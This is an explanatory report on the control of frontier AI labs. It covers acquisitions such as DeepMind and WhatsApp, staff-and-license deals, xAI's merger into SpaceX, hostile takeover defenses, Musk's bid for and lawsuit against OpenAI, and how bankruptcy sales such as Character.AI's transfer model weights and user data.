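The founders gained a great deal from the sale. Hodson estimated that Hassabis's stock was worth about £100 million. Google's money and computers supported AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and earned Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. He now directs much more AI research than he did at DeepMind in 2014. But he lost a secure right to refuse, since Alphabet can replace him or reorganize his unit again. Suleyman left Google in 2022, while Legg stayed.

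### WhatsApp and Instagram under Facebook

Facebook, now Meta, agreed to buy the messaging service WhatsApp for $19 billion in February 2014, a month after DeepMind's sale. WhatsApp's founders, Jan Koum and Brian Acton, told users that it would stay independent and free of ads. Koum also joined Facebook's board, where he had one vote, but Zuckerberg controlled the company.

In 2016 WhatsApp began sharing users' phone numbers with Facebook. The next year, the European Commission fined Facebook €110 million for saying during the merger review that it could not reliably match accounts across the two services. The fine was less than 1% of the purchase price, and Facebook kept WhatsApp.

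The founders also had a contract that let them collect all their remaining stock at once if Facebook started making money from WhatsApp without their consent. Acton told *Forbes* in 2018 that when he tried to use this clause, Facebook's lawyers answered that the company was only exploring ways to make money and had not put any into effect. Acton had left in 2017, giving up about $850 million, and Koum left the following year. WhatsApp introduced ads in 2025. Although the clause was quite specific and a large sum depended on it, the two sides still disagreed about whether Facebook had triggered it.

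Facebook bought Instagram, a photo app with 13 employees, in 2012, and Zuckerberg promised to let it grow independently. Its founders, Kevin Systrom and Mike Krieger, ran it with a good deal of freedom for six years, and it passed a billion users. They resigned in 2018 after Zuckerberg took more control. The promise lasted for years, while Instagram was growing quickly and Facebook had little reason to break it.

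### Hiring the staff and licensing the technology

Since 2024, large technology companies have often hired a start-up's leaders and paid for a license to its technology without buying the company. Most of the prices below come from press reports.

| Deal | Date | Price | What the larger company got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | March 2024 | $650 million | Two founders, most of the staff and a license |
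| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Both founders, some researchers and a license |
| Meta and Scale AI | June 2025 | $14.3 billion | The chief executive, some staff and a 49% stake without votes |
| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | The chief executive, some researchers and a license |
| Nvidia and Groq | December 2025 | $20 billion | The founder, other senior staff and a license |

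Inflection was Suleyman's next company after Google, and its deal with Microsoft made him head of Microsoft's consumer AI. Scale AI prepares training data, Windsurf makes programming tools and Groq designs chips.

A start-up made up mainly of talented people is easy to empty this way. Hart and Moore's model suggests that a firm without significant assets besides its people may be "rather flimsy", in the words of *The Nobel Prize* (2025), a biography of Hart. Nobody can own the staff, so the directors cannot stop them from leaving, and any promises the company made stay with the company. Character.AI kept its product but lost its founders, and announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. Meta received no voting rights in Scale AI, but Google and OpenAI still cut back their business with Scale because they no longer saw it as neutral.

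This route also avoids some of the scrutiny that a purchase attracts, though regulators have started to examine such deals regardless of their legal form. In 2024 Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger, then cleared it. Meta's purchase of the AI start-up Manus, an ordinary acquisition, faced problems in foreign investment review.

A trust or foundation with voting rights offers no protection when another company hires away a lab's staff. Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff in 2023 would have left the nonprofit in full control of a company with few employees. This would be harder at the largest labs today because the departing staff would need a license to the model weights and access to enormous computing power.

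### xAI's merger into SpaceX

SpaceX acquired xAI on February 2, 2026, in a deal that valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*). SpaceX paid in its own shares and valued xAI at $250 billion (Asplund, *Why SpaceX acquired xAI*), so xAI's investors received about a fifth of the combined company. The announced purpose was to build data centers in space.

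Musk controlled both companies, so the merger did not change who controlled xAI. xAI's staff also had no outside buyer from whom they could demand promises, as Hassabis had done in 2013. xAI had been a public benefit corporation but had dropped that status by 2024. About a week after the merger, two of its founders, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, announced that they were leaving, which left six of the original twelve.

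The merger changed xAI's finances and its likely succession. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described xAI as having billions of dollars in debt, strong rivals and little revenue compared with SpaceX. xAI now has a richer parent, but whoever controls SpaceX after Musk will also control the lab. Its investors can no longer sell the lab separately or choose a different leader for it, even if they think a rocket executive shouldn't run it.

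### Who stays after a sale

Acquired staff leave sooner than other new employees. Kim (2024), in *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, compared workers who joined American companies through start-up acquisitions with regular hires. The census data cover 3,700 acquisitions between 1990 and 2011, with 230,000 acquired workers and 1.6 million regular hires, according to Recruiting News Network's *The challenge of retaining startup talent after an acquisition*. Somers's *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why* reports that, in an earlier version of the research, 33% of acquired workers left within a year, compared with 12% of regular hires with similar skills and experience.

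The working paper *Organizational Mismatch* (Kim, 2020) argues that acquired workers leave more often than regular hires because most of them have no say in the sale. Regular hires chose to work for the buyer, while acquired workers may have joined a start-up to avoid doing so. The gap in departures was smaller for people who had been at the start-up longer, for teams whose founders stayed and for start-ups that the buyer kept as separate units. The last result suggests that independence helps a buyer keep staff, although buyers may also choose to leave alone the start-ups that are already working well.

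Akinci notes in a University of Liège thesis that research on whether founders stay after an acquisition, and for how long, is still limited. WhatsApp's two founders left after about three and four years, and Instagram's left after six. Two of DeepMind's three founders are still at Google after almost thirteen years. These famous cases are a poor sample, and many founders stay only until the last of their stock vests.

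Puranam, Singh and Zollo, in *Organizing for Innovation* (2006), found that technology firms were less likely to launch new products soon after a buyer absorbed them into its own organization. This effect faded as products matured, and it was mostly temporary for firms that had launched products before the sale. A buyer therefore has a good reason to let a young lab stay independent at first, and less reason once the lab has something to sell. DeepMind's history fits this pattern, since Google merged it into the main business when chatbots became a product.

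Where no court will enforce a promise, the loss of staff is often the main penalty for breaking it. Suppose that breaking the promise would be worth G to the owner, that n people would leave because of it, and that each departure would cost the owner v. The owner then has a reason to keep the promise only while

nv > G

If breaking the promise caused 300 people to leave, at a cost of $5 million each, the acquirer would have to gain more than $1.5 billion to come out ahead. If AI could do nine-tenths of those people's work, the cost might fall to $150 million. Control of the lab would probably be worth far more by then, so a promise that had held for ten years could fail just as the lab approached AGI.

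### What a sale can offer

Building a frontier model costs more than most independent labs can raise. Google covered DeepMind's losses for years, and xAI might have struggled to pay its debts alone. A large parent can also afford better protection against theft of the model weights. Hart and Moore's theory gives another reason to combine companies. In their yacht example, the chef should not own the galley while the skipper owns the hull, because neither part is any use without the other and each owner could demand better terms by threatening to withhold their part. A lab with good models but no computers is similarly vulnerable whenever it has to renew a contract with its supplier.

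A company that buys an AI lab may be more accountable than the lab's previous owners. A listed company has to publish audited accounts, and its shareholders can sue the directors. An independent DeepMind would have answered to its founders and a few investors, including Peter Thiel, who put in £1.4 million of the first £2 million. But Alphabet's other shareholders may have little influence over Google DeepMind, because Page and Brin hold most of the votes.

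A lab's independence from its parent company can entrench its founders. If the 2014 agreement worked as Hodson's source described, a board that included all three founders would have controlled any AGI that DeepMind built, and nobody outside the companies knew who else was on the board or how its members could be removed. Google's ownership at least allowed someone to overrule the founders. A board of outsiders with public rules and fixed terms would have been a better check on both Google and the founders, but neither side is known to have proposed one.

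Founders who don't need to sell can bargain hardest. DeepMind had plenty of cash in 2013, so Hassabis could have turned Google down. A lab that can't pay for its computers may have to accept whichever buyer appears, with few or no promises of independence.

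## Hostile bids and control contests over technology companies

DeepMind's founders chose to sell, but shareholders in a listed company can sell to a buyer whom the chief executive and the board don't want. A hostile bid is an attempt to take over a company against its board's wishes.

### How a bidder gets around the board

A merger normally needs the board's approval. A bidder who can't get it can make a tender offer, which is a public offer to buy shares directly from the shareholders, usually well above the market price. In the United States, the offer must stay open for at least 20 business days. If shareholders with most of the votes accept, the bidder can replace the directors.

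A bidder can also seek control through a proxy contest, in which it nominates candidates for the board and asks shareholders to vote for them. This is much cheaper than buying the company. Bidders often combine a proxy contest with an offer to buy shares, because friendly directors can remove the defenses that block the offer.

The best-known defense is the poison pill, which the lawyer Martin Lipton devised in 1982. The board gives every shareholder except the acquirer a right to buy new shares at a discount if anyone acquires more than a set percentage of the company without its consent. Suppose a company has 100 million shares at $50 each, the threshold is 15%, and each right buys one new share for $25. If a bidder just crosses the threshold and all the other shareholders use their rights, they buy about 85 million new shares, and the bidder's stake falls from about 15% to about 8%.

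| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bidder's shares | 15 million | 15 million |
| Other shareholders' shares | 85 million | 170 million |
| Bidder's stake | 15% | 8.1% |
| Value of the company | $5 billion | $7.125 billion |
| Value per share | $50 | $38.51 |
| Value of the bidder's shares | $750 million | $578 million |

The company is worth more only because the other shareholders have paid $2.125 billion for new shares. The bidder has lost $172 million to them, and its percentage stake has fallen by almost half. Bidders therefore hardly ever cross the threshold that triggers the pill. They try to persuade the board to withdraw it, or they try to replace the directors with ones who will.

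A staggered board is slow to replace because typically only a third of its directors stand for election each year, so a bidder has to win two annual votes to gain a majority. In 2011 a Delaware court let Airgas, a supplier of industrial gases, keep its poison pill against a $70-a-share offer from Air Products. Air Products had already won three seats on Airgas's staggered board, but even those three directors had come to think the offer was too low. Four years later Airgas agreed to sell itself to another company for $143 a share.

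Special voting shares, such as Zuckerberg's at Meta or the founders' 50.1% share at Anthropic, are a still stronger defense, because a bidder cannot gain control even by buying everyone else's stock.

### How often hostile bids happen and succeed

Hostile bids are uncommon. Andrade, Mitchell and Stafford (2001), in *New Evidence and Perspectives on Mergers*, examined 4,256 takeovers of listed American companies between 1973 and 1998. About 8% involved a hostile bid at some point, and the hostile bidder won in roughly half of those. Hostile bids occurred in 14% of takeovers in the 1980s and 4% in the 1990s, by which time courts had accepted poison pills and many states had passed laws restricting takeovers. These figures probably understate the influence of hostile bids, since a board may agree to a friendly deal because it expects a hostile one.

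The success of a hostile bid depends heavily on the target's defenses. *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards* (Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian, 2002) examined hostile bids made between 1996 and 2000. The first bidder won 34% of the time against companies without an effective staggered board and 14% of the time against companies with one. Among targets without an effective staggered board, 34% stayed independent, compared with 61% of those with one.

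### Microsoft and Yahoo, 2008

On February 1, 2008, Microsoft publicly offered $44.6 billion for the internet company Yahoo, or $31 a share, 62% above the previous day's price. Yahoo had a poison pill, but all its directors stood for election every year, so Microsoft could have replaced them in one vote.

Yahoo's board called the offer too low. It also promised generous severance pay to employees who lost their jobs after a takeover, and explored an advertising deal with Google, Microsoft's main rival. Microsoft raised its offer to $33, but Jerry Yang, Yahoo's co-founder and chief executive, wanted $37. On May 3 Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, withdrew the offer, saying that during a long proxy contest Yahoo would take steps that made it undesirable to buy.

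The investor Carl Icahn then started his own proxy contest, which he settled in exchange for three board seats. By November, during the financial crisis, Yahoo's shares had fallen below $10 and Yang had announced he would step down. Verizon bought the main business in 2017 for about $4.5 billion. The refusal was not as bad for Yahoo's shareholders as that price makes it look, because they also kept a stake in Alibaba that became worth tens of billions of dollars.

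An AI lab's board could copy these tactics by licensing its models to the bidder's competitors. It could even publish the weights, which would leave the bidder with much less to buy, but this could never be undone.

### Musk and Twitter, 2022

Elon Musk disclosed on April 4, 2022 that he owned about 9% of Twitter. He agreed to join the board, which would have limited his stake to 14.9%, but then decided not to. On April 14 he offered to buy the company for $54.20 a share, or about $44 billion.

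The board adopted a poison pill the next day, with a 15% threshold. Each right would have let a shareholder buy $420 worth of stock for $210. At Twitter's share price of about $45, shareholders would have received more than nine new shares for every old one, enough to cut a 15% stake to less than 2%. But the pill could not make the offer unattractive to shareholders. Musk soon showed that he had the money, no rival buyer appeared, and the board accepted his price on April 25.

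Musk had waived the usual inspection of Twitter's books, and the contract let the company ask a court to make him complete the purchase. When technology shares fell, he tried to withdraw, saying Twitter had misled him about the number of fake accounts. Twitter sued in Delaware. Shortly before the trial, Musk agreed to pay the original price, and he took over on October 27.

The directors first tried to keep Musk out, then went to court to make him take control. Both decisions were consistent with a duty to the shareholders, for whom $54.20 a share had become an excellent price. The contract did not require Musk to keep any of Twitter's rules about what people could post. Twitter's investors also sued Musk, accusing him of trying to manipulate the share price before the takeover. A jury found against him, and in August 2026 he appealed an order that upheld most of the verdict, according to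 Mealey's *Elon Musk Appeals Order Mostly Upholding Verdict In Stock-Price Manipulation Case* (2026).

Musk dismissed the chief executive and other senior managers on the day he took over Twitter, and became its only director. About half of the roughly 7,500 employees lost their jobs a week later, and in April 2023 Musk told the BBC that about 1,500 remained. In counterclaims against Musk, OpenAI (2025) alleged that he had fired about 80% of the staff, but many of them had resigned after he demanded that they commit to an "extremely hardcore" workplace.

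Musk also made fast, capricious changes to what Twitter's hundreds of millions of users could post. In November 2022 he restored Donald Trump's account after an online poll, and the company stopped enforcing its policy on COVID-19 misinformation. In December it suspended several journalists, some of whom had reported on an account that tracked Musk's private jet, and reinstated most of them within days. That month it also banned links to rival social networks, then dropped the ban about a day later.

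After Musk took over Twitter, its legal obligations lasted better than its own promises. The company left the European Union's voluntary code on disinformation in 2023, but it remained subject to the EU's Digital Services Act, and the European Commission fined it €120 million under that law in December 2025. By then Musk had renamed the company X and sold it to xAI, so the takeover of a social network also gave a frontier AI lab a large supply of data and users.

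### The offer for OpenAI

Musk had sought control of OpenAI long before he bid for it. According to OpenAI's counterclaims, in 2017 he demanded to be chief executive of its planned for-profit arm, with most of the shares and board seats. His co-founder Ilya Sutskever objected by email that OpenAI's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". Musk then proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, and left the board in February 2018 after the others refused. This account comes from his opponents, though it quotes his emails at length.

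On February 10, 2025, Musk's lawyer sent OpenAI's board a letter offering $97.375 billion in cash for all the assets of the nonprofit that controlled its business (Toberoff, 2025). The bidders were xAI and investment firms including Baron Capital, Valor, Atreides, Vy Fund III, Emanuel Capital and Eight Partners. Musk had also asked Mark Zuckerberg to help finance the bid, according to court documents described in Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk Asked Mark Zuckerberg to Join OpenAI Buying Bid*. The letter named neither Zuckerberg nor Meta.

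The letter committed the buyers to very little. They first wanted to inspect OpenAI's accounts, forecasts and facilities and talk to its managers, and they alone would judge whether the results were satisfactory. The two sides would then have to negotiate a full contract. The buyers had also set the price on the assumption that the nonprofit completely controlled the for-profit companies, as OpenAI had stated publicly. The offer would lapse by May 10 unless the parties signed a contract. Twitter had held Musk to his purchase of the company, but OpenAI could not have done the same if it had signed the letter and he had changed his mind.

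Two days after Musk made the offer, his lawyers told the court hearing his lawsuit against OpenAI that he would withdraw it if the board stopped its planned conversion to a for-profit. They called it "a serious offer", according to The Washington Times (2025), but OpenAI called it a sham. In its counterclaims, OpenAI pointed out that the letter contained no proof of financing, and that one backer, Ron Baron, said on television that he had committed only $5 million and had done little work on the deal. OpenAI also alleged that the price was a joke about 974 Praf, a character in one of Musk's favorite science fiction novels. In August 2025, the judge let OpenAI pursue its claims about the bid (The Star, *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court*, 2025).

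Musk's motive is unclear. As a competitor, he would gain from delaying OpenAI's fundraising, and his offer to withdraw suggests that stopping the conversion mattered to him at least as much as buying the assets. But the bid may have been serious, since he had tried to get control of OpenAI before, and people had also doubted his offer for Twitter, which he went on to buy.

### Why OpenAI's board could say no

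The board unanimously rejected the offer on February 14. *'OpenAI is not for sale'* (Ghaffary and Metz, 2025) quotes the board's lawyer as saying that the directors' "sole fiduciary duty" was to OpenAI's mission.

When Elon Musk bid for OpenAI, its nonprofit had no shareholders to receive a tender offer or vote in a proxy contest. The nonprofit's directors did not have to take the best price, as Nolan (2025) explains in *Elon Musk’s $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI could cause problems*. They could refuse if they believed that ownership by Musk would not serve the mission. An ordinary company's board may also refuse a good price, as Airgas's did, but its shareholders can vote the directors out.

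This freedom also protects the directors. Altman was on the board that rejected the offer, and he would very probably have lost his job if the company had been sold to Musk. The charity kept control but gave up $97 billion, which would have paid for a great deal of safety research or other charitable work. No owner could force the board to explain how it had weighed that cost. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were the main outside check.

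### The price of the nonprofit's stake

The bid still mattered after it was rejected. OpenAI was planning to convert its business into a company that the nonprofit would no longer control, and to compensate the nonprofit with shares. The attorneys general could object if it received too few. Because an outsider had offered $97.4 billion for everything the nonprofit had, it was hard to argue that fair compensation could be worth less. Nolan notes that California could have blocked the conversion on those grounds.

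OpenAI was then discussing a valuation of up to $300 billion with investors. To match Musk's bid, the nonprofit would have needed about 32% of the company at that valuation, or 62% at the October 2024 valuation of $157 billion. A larger stake for the nonprofit would have meant smaller stakes for investors and employees.

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, and in October the nonprofit received a 26% stake. At the new valuation of $500 billion, the stake was worth about $130 billion, comfortably more than Musk's offer. This was largely because OpenAI's valuation had risen; at $300 billion, the stake would have been worth only $78 billion. The comparison must also account for control, which Musk wanted to buy and the nonprofit kept. Nobody has shown how much the bid affected the final percentage.

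### The lawsuit

Musk also tried to change OpenAI's leadership through the courts, which could remove its leaders even though no bidder could. He sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves and broken a charitable trust by turning the nonprofit into a source of private profit. If he had won, the judge could have removed both men, undone the for-profit company and ordered OpenAI and Microsoft to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

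In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to stop the restructuring before a trial. At the trial in Oakland in spring 2026, Altman testified that the founders had not thought any one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are", according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). On May 18, after deliberating for less than two hours, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, because he had known about the conduct he complained of for more than three years. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims.

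Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a trust. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). The appeal may be difficult to win because appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, such as the date when Musk knew enough to sue. MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026) reported on July 1 that Judge Gonzalez Rogers had sent the claims without a final judgment, including Musk's antitrust claims, to a mediator.

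A separate antitrust case that Musk's companies brought against OpenAI goes to a jury in Texas in March 2027, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026).

### Should AI labs be open to takeover?

The legal scholar Henry Manne made the classic case for hostile takeovers in 1965. He argued that when managers run a company badly, its share price falls, so someone who could run it better can buy it cheaply. Managers who know this have a reason to do their jobs well even if no bid comes.

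In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003), Bertrand and Mullainathan compared American companies before and after their states passed laws that made takeovers harder. Protected managers paid higher wages, closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, and productivity and profits fell. Later researchers have questioned how much difference these laws made, since companies could already use poison pills against takeovers.

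A lower share price makes a company more vulnerable to takeover, and caution can lower the price as much as incompetence. Suppose a lab worth $500 billion holds back a profitable but dangerous model, and its value drops to $400 billion. A bidder who intends to release the model could offer shareholders $480 billion, a 20% premium, and still expect to gain $20 billion. The shareholders would have good financial reasons to accept. A reckless lab might never face such a bid, because investors may not notice the danger until after an accident.

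Takeovers can also be quick. Musk and Twitter's board signed a contract 11 days after his offer, and the American antitrust officials who had to clear the deal considered its effect on competition, not how he would use the platform. A lab's new owner would get the access credentials the day the sale closed and could start changing the model's rules immediately.

Very few buyers could afford a hostile bid for a company like OpenAI, whose valuation had reached $852 billion by the time of the trial. Most of those buyers are technology companies that already build frontier models or supply the chips and computers for them, so a successful bid would probably put two major parts of the AI industry under the same control. For now, voting arrangements protect all five main American labs from a hostile purchase of shares. If one of those labs gave up its special voting rights to please investors,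 the richest bidder might take over its leadership when its share price was low.

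## Bankruptcy of an AI company

Special voting rights give little protection once an AI lab cannot pay its debts, even if they can keep out a hostile bidder. In a bankruptcy, creditors come before shareholders, and a court can approve the sale of the whole business without a shareholder vote. If Anthropic went through such a sale, the buyer would own the model weights, and the founders' 50.1% share and the trust's right to choose directors would apply only to the company that had sold them.

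### From the filing to the auction

An American company that wants to keep operating while it deals with its debts usually files under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code. Its board normally makes that decision, though unpaid creditors can sometimes force a case. The filing immediately freezes most creditor action, including lawsuits, debt collection and seizure of property. An unpaid cloud company, for example, could not keep a lab's model weights as compensation. Regulators can still enforce the law during the freeze, but they generally can't collect money.

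The existing managers usually stay in charge, as the "debtor in possession". They can run the business day to day but need the court's permission to sell major assets or take out secured loans. The judge can replace them with an independent trustee for fraud or gross mismanagement. Lenders often have more influence than the judge over who manages the company. A bankrupt lab would need new loans to keep its computers running, and the lenders could insist on a new chief executive or a quick sale.

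The company can also drop leases and many other contracts. The other party can then claim damages, but it often recovers only a fraction of what it is owed. For leases on buildings, the law caps the claim for future rent at three years' worth or less.

Some companies leave Chapter 11 through a reorganization plan, which often cancels the old shares and gives creditors new ones. A sale under Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code is usually faster. The company picks an opening bidder, called the stalking horse, whose offer sets a minimum price. The judge approves rules for the auction, and other bidders make offers. At a hearing, the judge then considers whether the company has a sound business reason to sell, everyone affected had fair notice, the price is reasonable, and the buyer acted in good faith. The judge may approve a lower bid that is more certain to close. A bidder's plans for the technology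 matter mainly if they would break the law.

A lender whose loan is secured on the company's assets can normally bid the amount it is owed, instead of cash, when those assets are sold. Suppose an investor buys $10 billion of a lab's secured loans for $4 billion because other lenders expect a default. The investor can then bid up to $10 billion for the assets without more cash, while other bidders would need cash for their whole bid. Buying a troubled lab's debt could therefore be a cheap way to take control of it.

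### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI, whose founders had left for Google in 2024, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* put its debts at more than $50 million. Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reports that investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. At least seven families had sued it over suicides or other harm to users, and it was also losing money. It spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, and its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, according to the chief executive's court declaration, cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. It had given up developing its own base models and was adapting models whose weights other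 companies had published.

Character.AI split its assets into two lots. Disney, which had demanded in 2025 that Character.AI stop using Disney characters, offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive license to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, formed one day before Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder for the app and its users' chats, offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that the judge approved the LLC as opening bidder only on condition that Character.AI name the LLC's backer. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

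Bankruptcy law gives personal data some special protection. If a company's privacy policy forbids passing data to outsiders, a sale must either respect the policy or go through a review. An official called a consumer privacy ombudsman advises the judge, who then weighs the circumstances and checks that nobody has shown the sale would break another law. Character.AI told users in its policy that it did not sell personal information for money, but the policy also allowed a transfer if the company was sold. The Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous" and noted that the company had updated it on July 1, while looking for a buyer (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). An ombudsman joined the case in November.

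In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia listed nine conditions for any buyer of Character.AI and its data. The standard sale contract that the company filed on November 5 contained none of them (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). A coalition of 42 attorneys general then objected to the sale itself, which covered more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. Users had discussed self-harm and eating disorders with characters posing as therapists. The states argued that the buyer would not have to follow the old privacy policy or delete data on request (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*).

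Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million, Character.AI announced on December 2 in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Of that, $24.7 million was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The buyer will get the brand, website, apps and AI models, along with adult users' accounts and chat histories. It will not get the accounts or data of users under 18, probably in part because the states objected. The court still has to approve both sales at a hearing on December 7 and 8, and Character.AI expects to complete them around December 31.

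The auction took place about seven weeks after the filing. If Disney pays entirely in cash, the cash from the two buyers comes to about $45 million. That is less than the company owes, even before lawyers' fees, so the company's shareholders will probably get nothing.

### Which promises bind a buyer

A Section 363 sale can transfer assets "free and clear" of earlier claims. Creditors get a share of the price but usually can't pursue the buyer.

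| What the lab had | What usually happens in the sale |
|---|---|
| Debts and most lawsuits | They stay with the old company, which pays what it can from the price |
| Contracts and leases | The buyer chooses which to take over, and someone pays the arrears on those |
| Promises about users' data | They may limit the sale, but the judge can allow an exception after a review |
| A published safety policy | It does not bind the buyer unless the contract or the court's order includes it |
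| Laws on AI and privacy | They apply to the buyer as to any other owner |

Even for user data, lawyers and advocates disagree about how much protection survives. Sydney Saubestre, a privacy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Smalley that a buyer would be bound by Character.AI's earlier policy but could change it for users who consented, perhaps in return for a reward. Her view is more optimistic than the states' reading of the contract.

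A bankrupt lab can sell its model weights outright or license them to several buyers. Its managers have to raise money for creditors, so they may prefer licensing if it would bring in more than an exclusive sale. More buyers would then have access to a powerful model.

Excluding users' chats from a sale does not remove what a model has already learned from them, so the states asked the judge to also exclude models trained on the most sensitive data. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) describes two precedents they cited. In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission made WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy any models built with personal information it had collected from children under 13 through its Kurbo app. The commission had already imposed a similar order on Everalbum, a photo app that used people's faces. At a frontier lab,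 such an order could destroy the most valuable asset, so creditors would fight it hard.

Safety commitments have no comparable protection. A lab's promise to test its models before release creates neither a debt nor a property right, and a public benefit purpose in its charter stays with the old company. A judge could write safety conditions into the sale order if a regulator asked, but conditions that lowered the price would reduce what creditors receive.

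OpenAI's nonprofit parent might do somewhat better because its right to use the company's models is in a contract. Bankruptcy law generally lets the holder of a technology license keep using what existed on the day of the filing, even if the bankrupt company drops the contract. If a court treated the nonprofit's right as such a license, the nonprofit could keep using the existing models but would probably lose its claim to staff time and future models. California could also make the untested argument that OpenAI can't cancel its memorandum with the state like an ordinary contract, because the memorandum is an exercise of the state's power to regulate charities.

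### When a shareholder goes bankrupt

A lab can also get new owners when one of its investors fails. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, invested $500 million in Anthropic before collapsing in November 2022. In 2024, with court approval, the managers of FTX's bankruptcy estate sold the whole stake to repay creditors.

They sold about two-thirds of it in March for $884 million, at $30 a share. The largest buyer, at nearly $500 million, was a company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund. Smaller buyers included the trading firm Jane Street, the Ford Foundation and funds run by Fidelity. A second group, led by the investment firm G Squared, agreed to buy the rest by early June for $452 million. The two deals totaled about $1.3 billion, more than two and a half times what FTX had paid.

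CNBC reported in March 2024 that Anthropic had refused money from Saudi Arabia, citing national security. Its founders were not part of the sale talks but had the right to object to possible buyers. That right came with the shares, so it limited what the estate could do, whereas a promise Anthropic had only published would not have. It also left the founders to decide which buyers to oppose, and a fund from another Gulf state became the largest buyer.

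FTX's Anthropic shares carried no votes, so their sale did not change who controlled the company. A controlling founder's personal bankruptcy could have a greater effect on control. If creditors forced Zuckerberg to sell his Meta shares, he would lose control without the buyers gaining it, because the shares generally lose their extra votes when sold.

### How likely a frontier lab is to fail

Historically, about half a percent of listed companies have gone bankrupt or been liquidated each year. The risk is probably lower for Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division because their parent companies have large advertising businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic have to meet their commitments from their own revenue and whatever investors will provide.

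Anthropic's main risk is the $417 billion in future leases that Hoffman and colleagues found in its filing. If the payments were spread evenly over ten years, they would come to about $42 billion a year. The $26 billion that Anthropic raised in its private share sale in November would cover about seven and a half months of payments. If other costs also took 30 cents of every dollar of revenue, Anthropic would need about $60 billion of revenue a year to break even. The actual schedule may be very different, since many data centers take years to build and the payments may rise with Anthropic's revenue.

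A lab with more computers than it needs can try to rent out the spare ones. That works well if only one lab is in trouble. If demand for AI falls everywhere, other companies will have spare computers too, and rents will fall when the lab most needs the income.

In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to the risks in the global financial system. Its Financial Stability Report called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The financing is circular because some chip and cloud companies invest in labs that then spend the money on those companies' products. These investors have a reason to save a struggling lab, since its failure would lose them both an investment and a customer, but the same ties mean they may be short of money when the lab is.

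The risk at a heavily committed lab is therefore probably above the average for listed companies. Assuming a 2% annual risk for each company, which is a guess, the chance that at least one of OpenAI and Anthropic would go bankrupt within five years is about 18%. This calculation treats their risks as independent, which they are not.

Control could change well before a bankruptcy. Loan agreements often require a company to keep a minimum amount of cash or to get the lender's consent before selling major assets. A company that breaks these terms needs a waiver from the lender, who can ask for a new chief executive or board seats in return. The founders' extra votes do not help them, because the lender can refuse to grant the waiver.

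### Why a government might step in first

The 2009 bankruptcy of General Motors showed how a government can use Section 363 to take over a company. The Obama administration had already pushed out the chief executive, Rick Wagoner, in March as a condition of further help. General Motors filed on June 1, and by July 10 a new company had bought its best assets. The US Treasury, which financed the bankruptcy, owned about 61% of the new company and sold its last shares in December 2013.

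If the company had an AGI, a government would have stronger reasons to act before an auction. Serious bidders would want to examine the system, giving more people a chance to copy it. Staff also tend to leave failing companies, as many did at Character.AI, and a lab that lost its security engineers would find it harder to protect its weights. Screening foreign investment could keep out some buyers, but it would not establish whether an American bidder was fit to control the system.

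Public agencies and hospitals may also depend on the lab's models. Chapter 11 lets a company keep serving its customers, but only while someone pays for the computers. If the lab canceled hundreds of billions of dollars in leases, the data center owners might be unable to repay their loans.

The government could rescue the lab without buying it, by guaranteeing its leases, paying in advance for years of access or persuading a healthier company to take it over. Any of these would give the government bargaining power over the lab's leaders. A president could also let the lab get desperate and then demand that its models follow the administration's instructions, or offer generous terms to a political ally.

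A lab that expects the government to rescue it with public money has less reason to limit its borrowing, which could make a rescue more likely. With five American labs competing, the government might prefer to let one fail and have its customers switch to another. It would find that harder to accept if the failing lab were far ahead of the rest.

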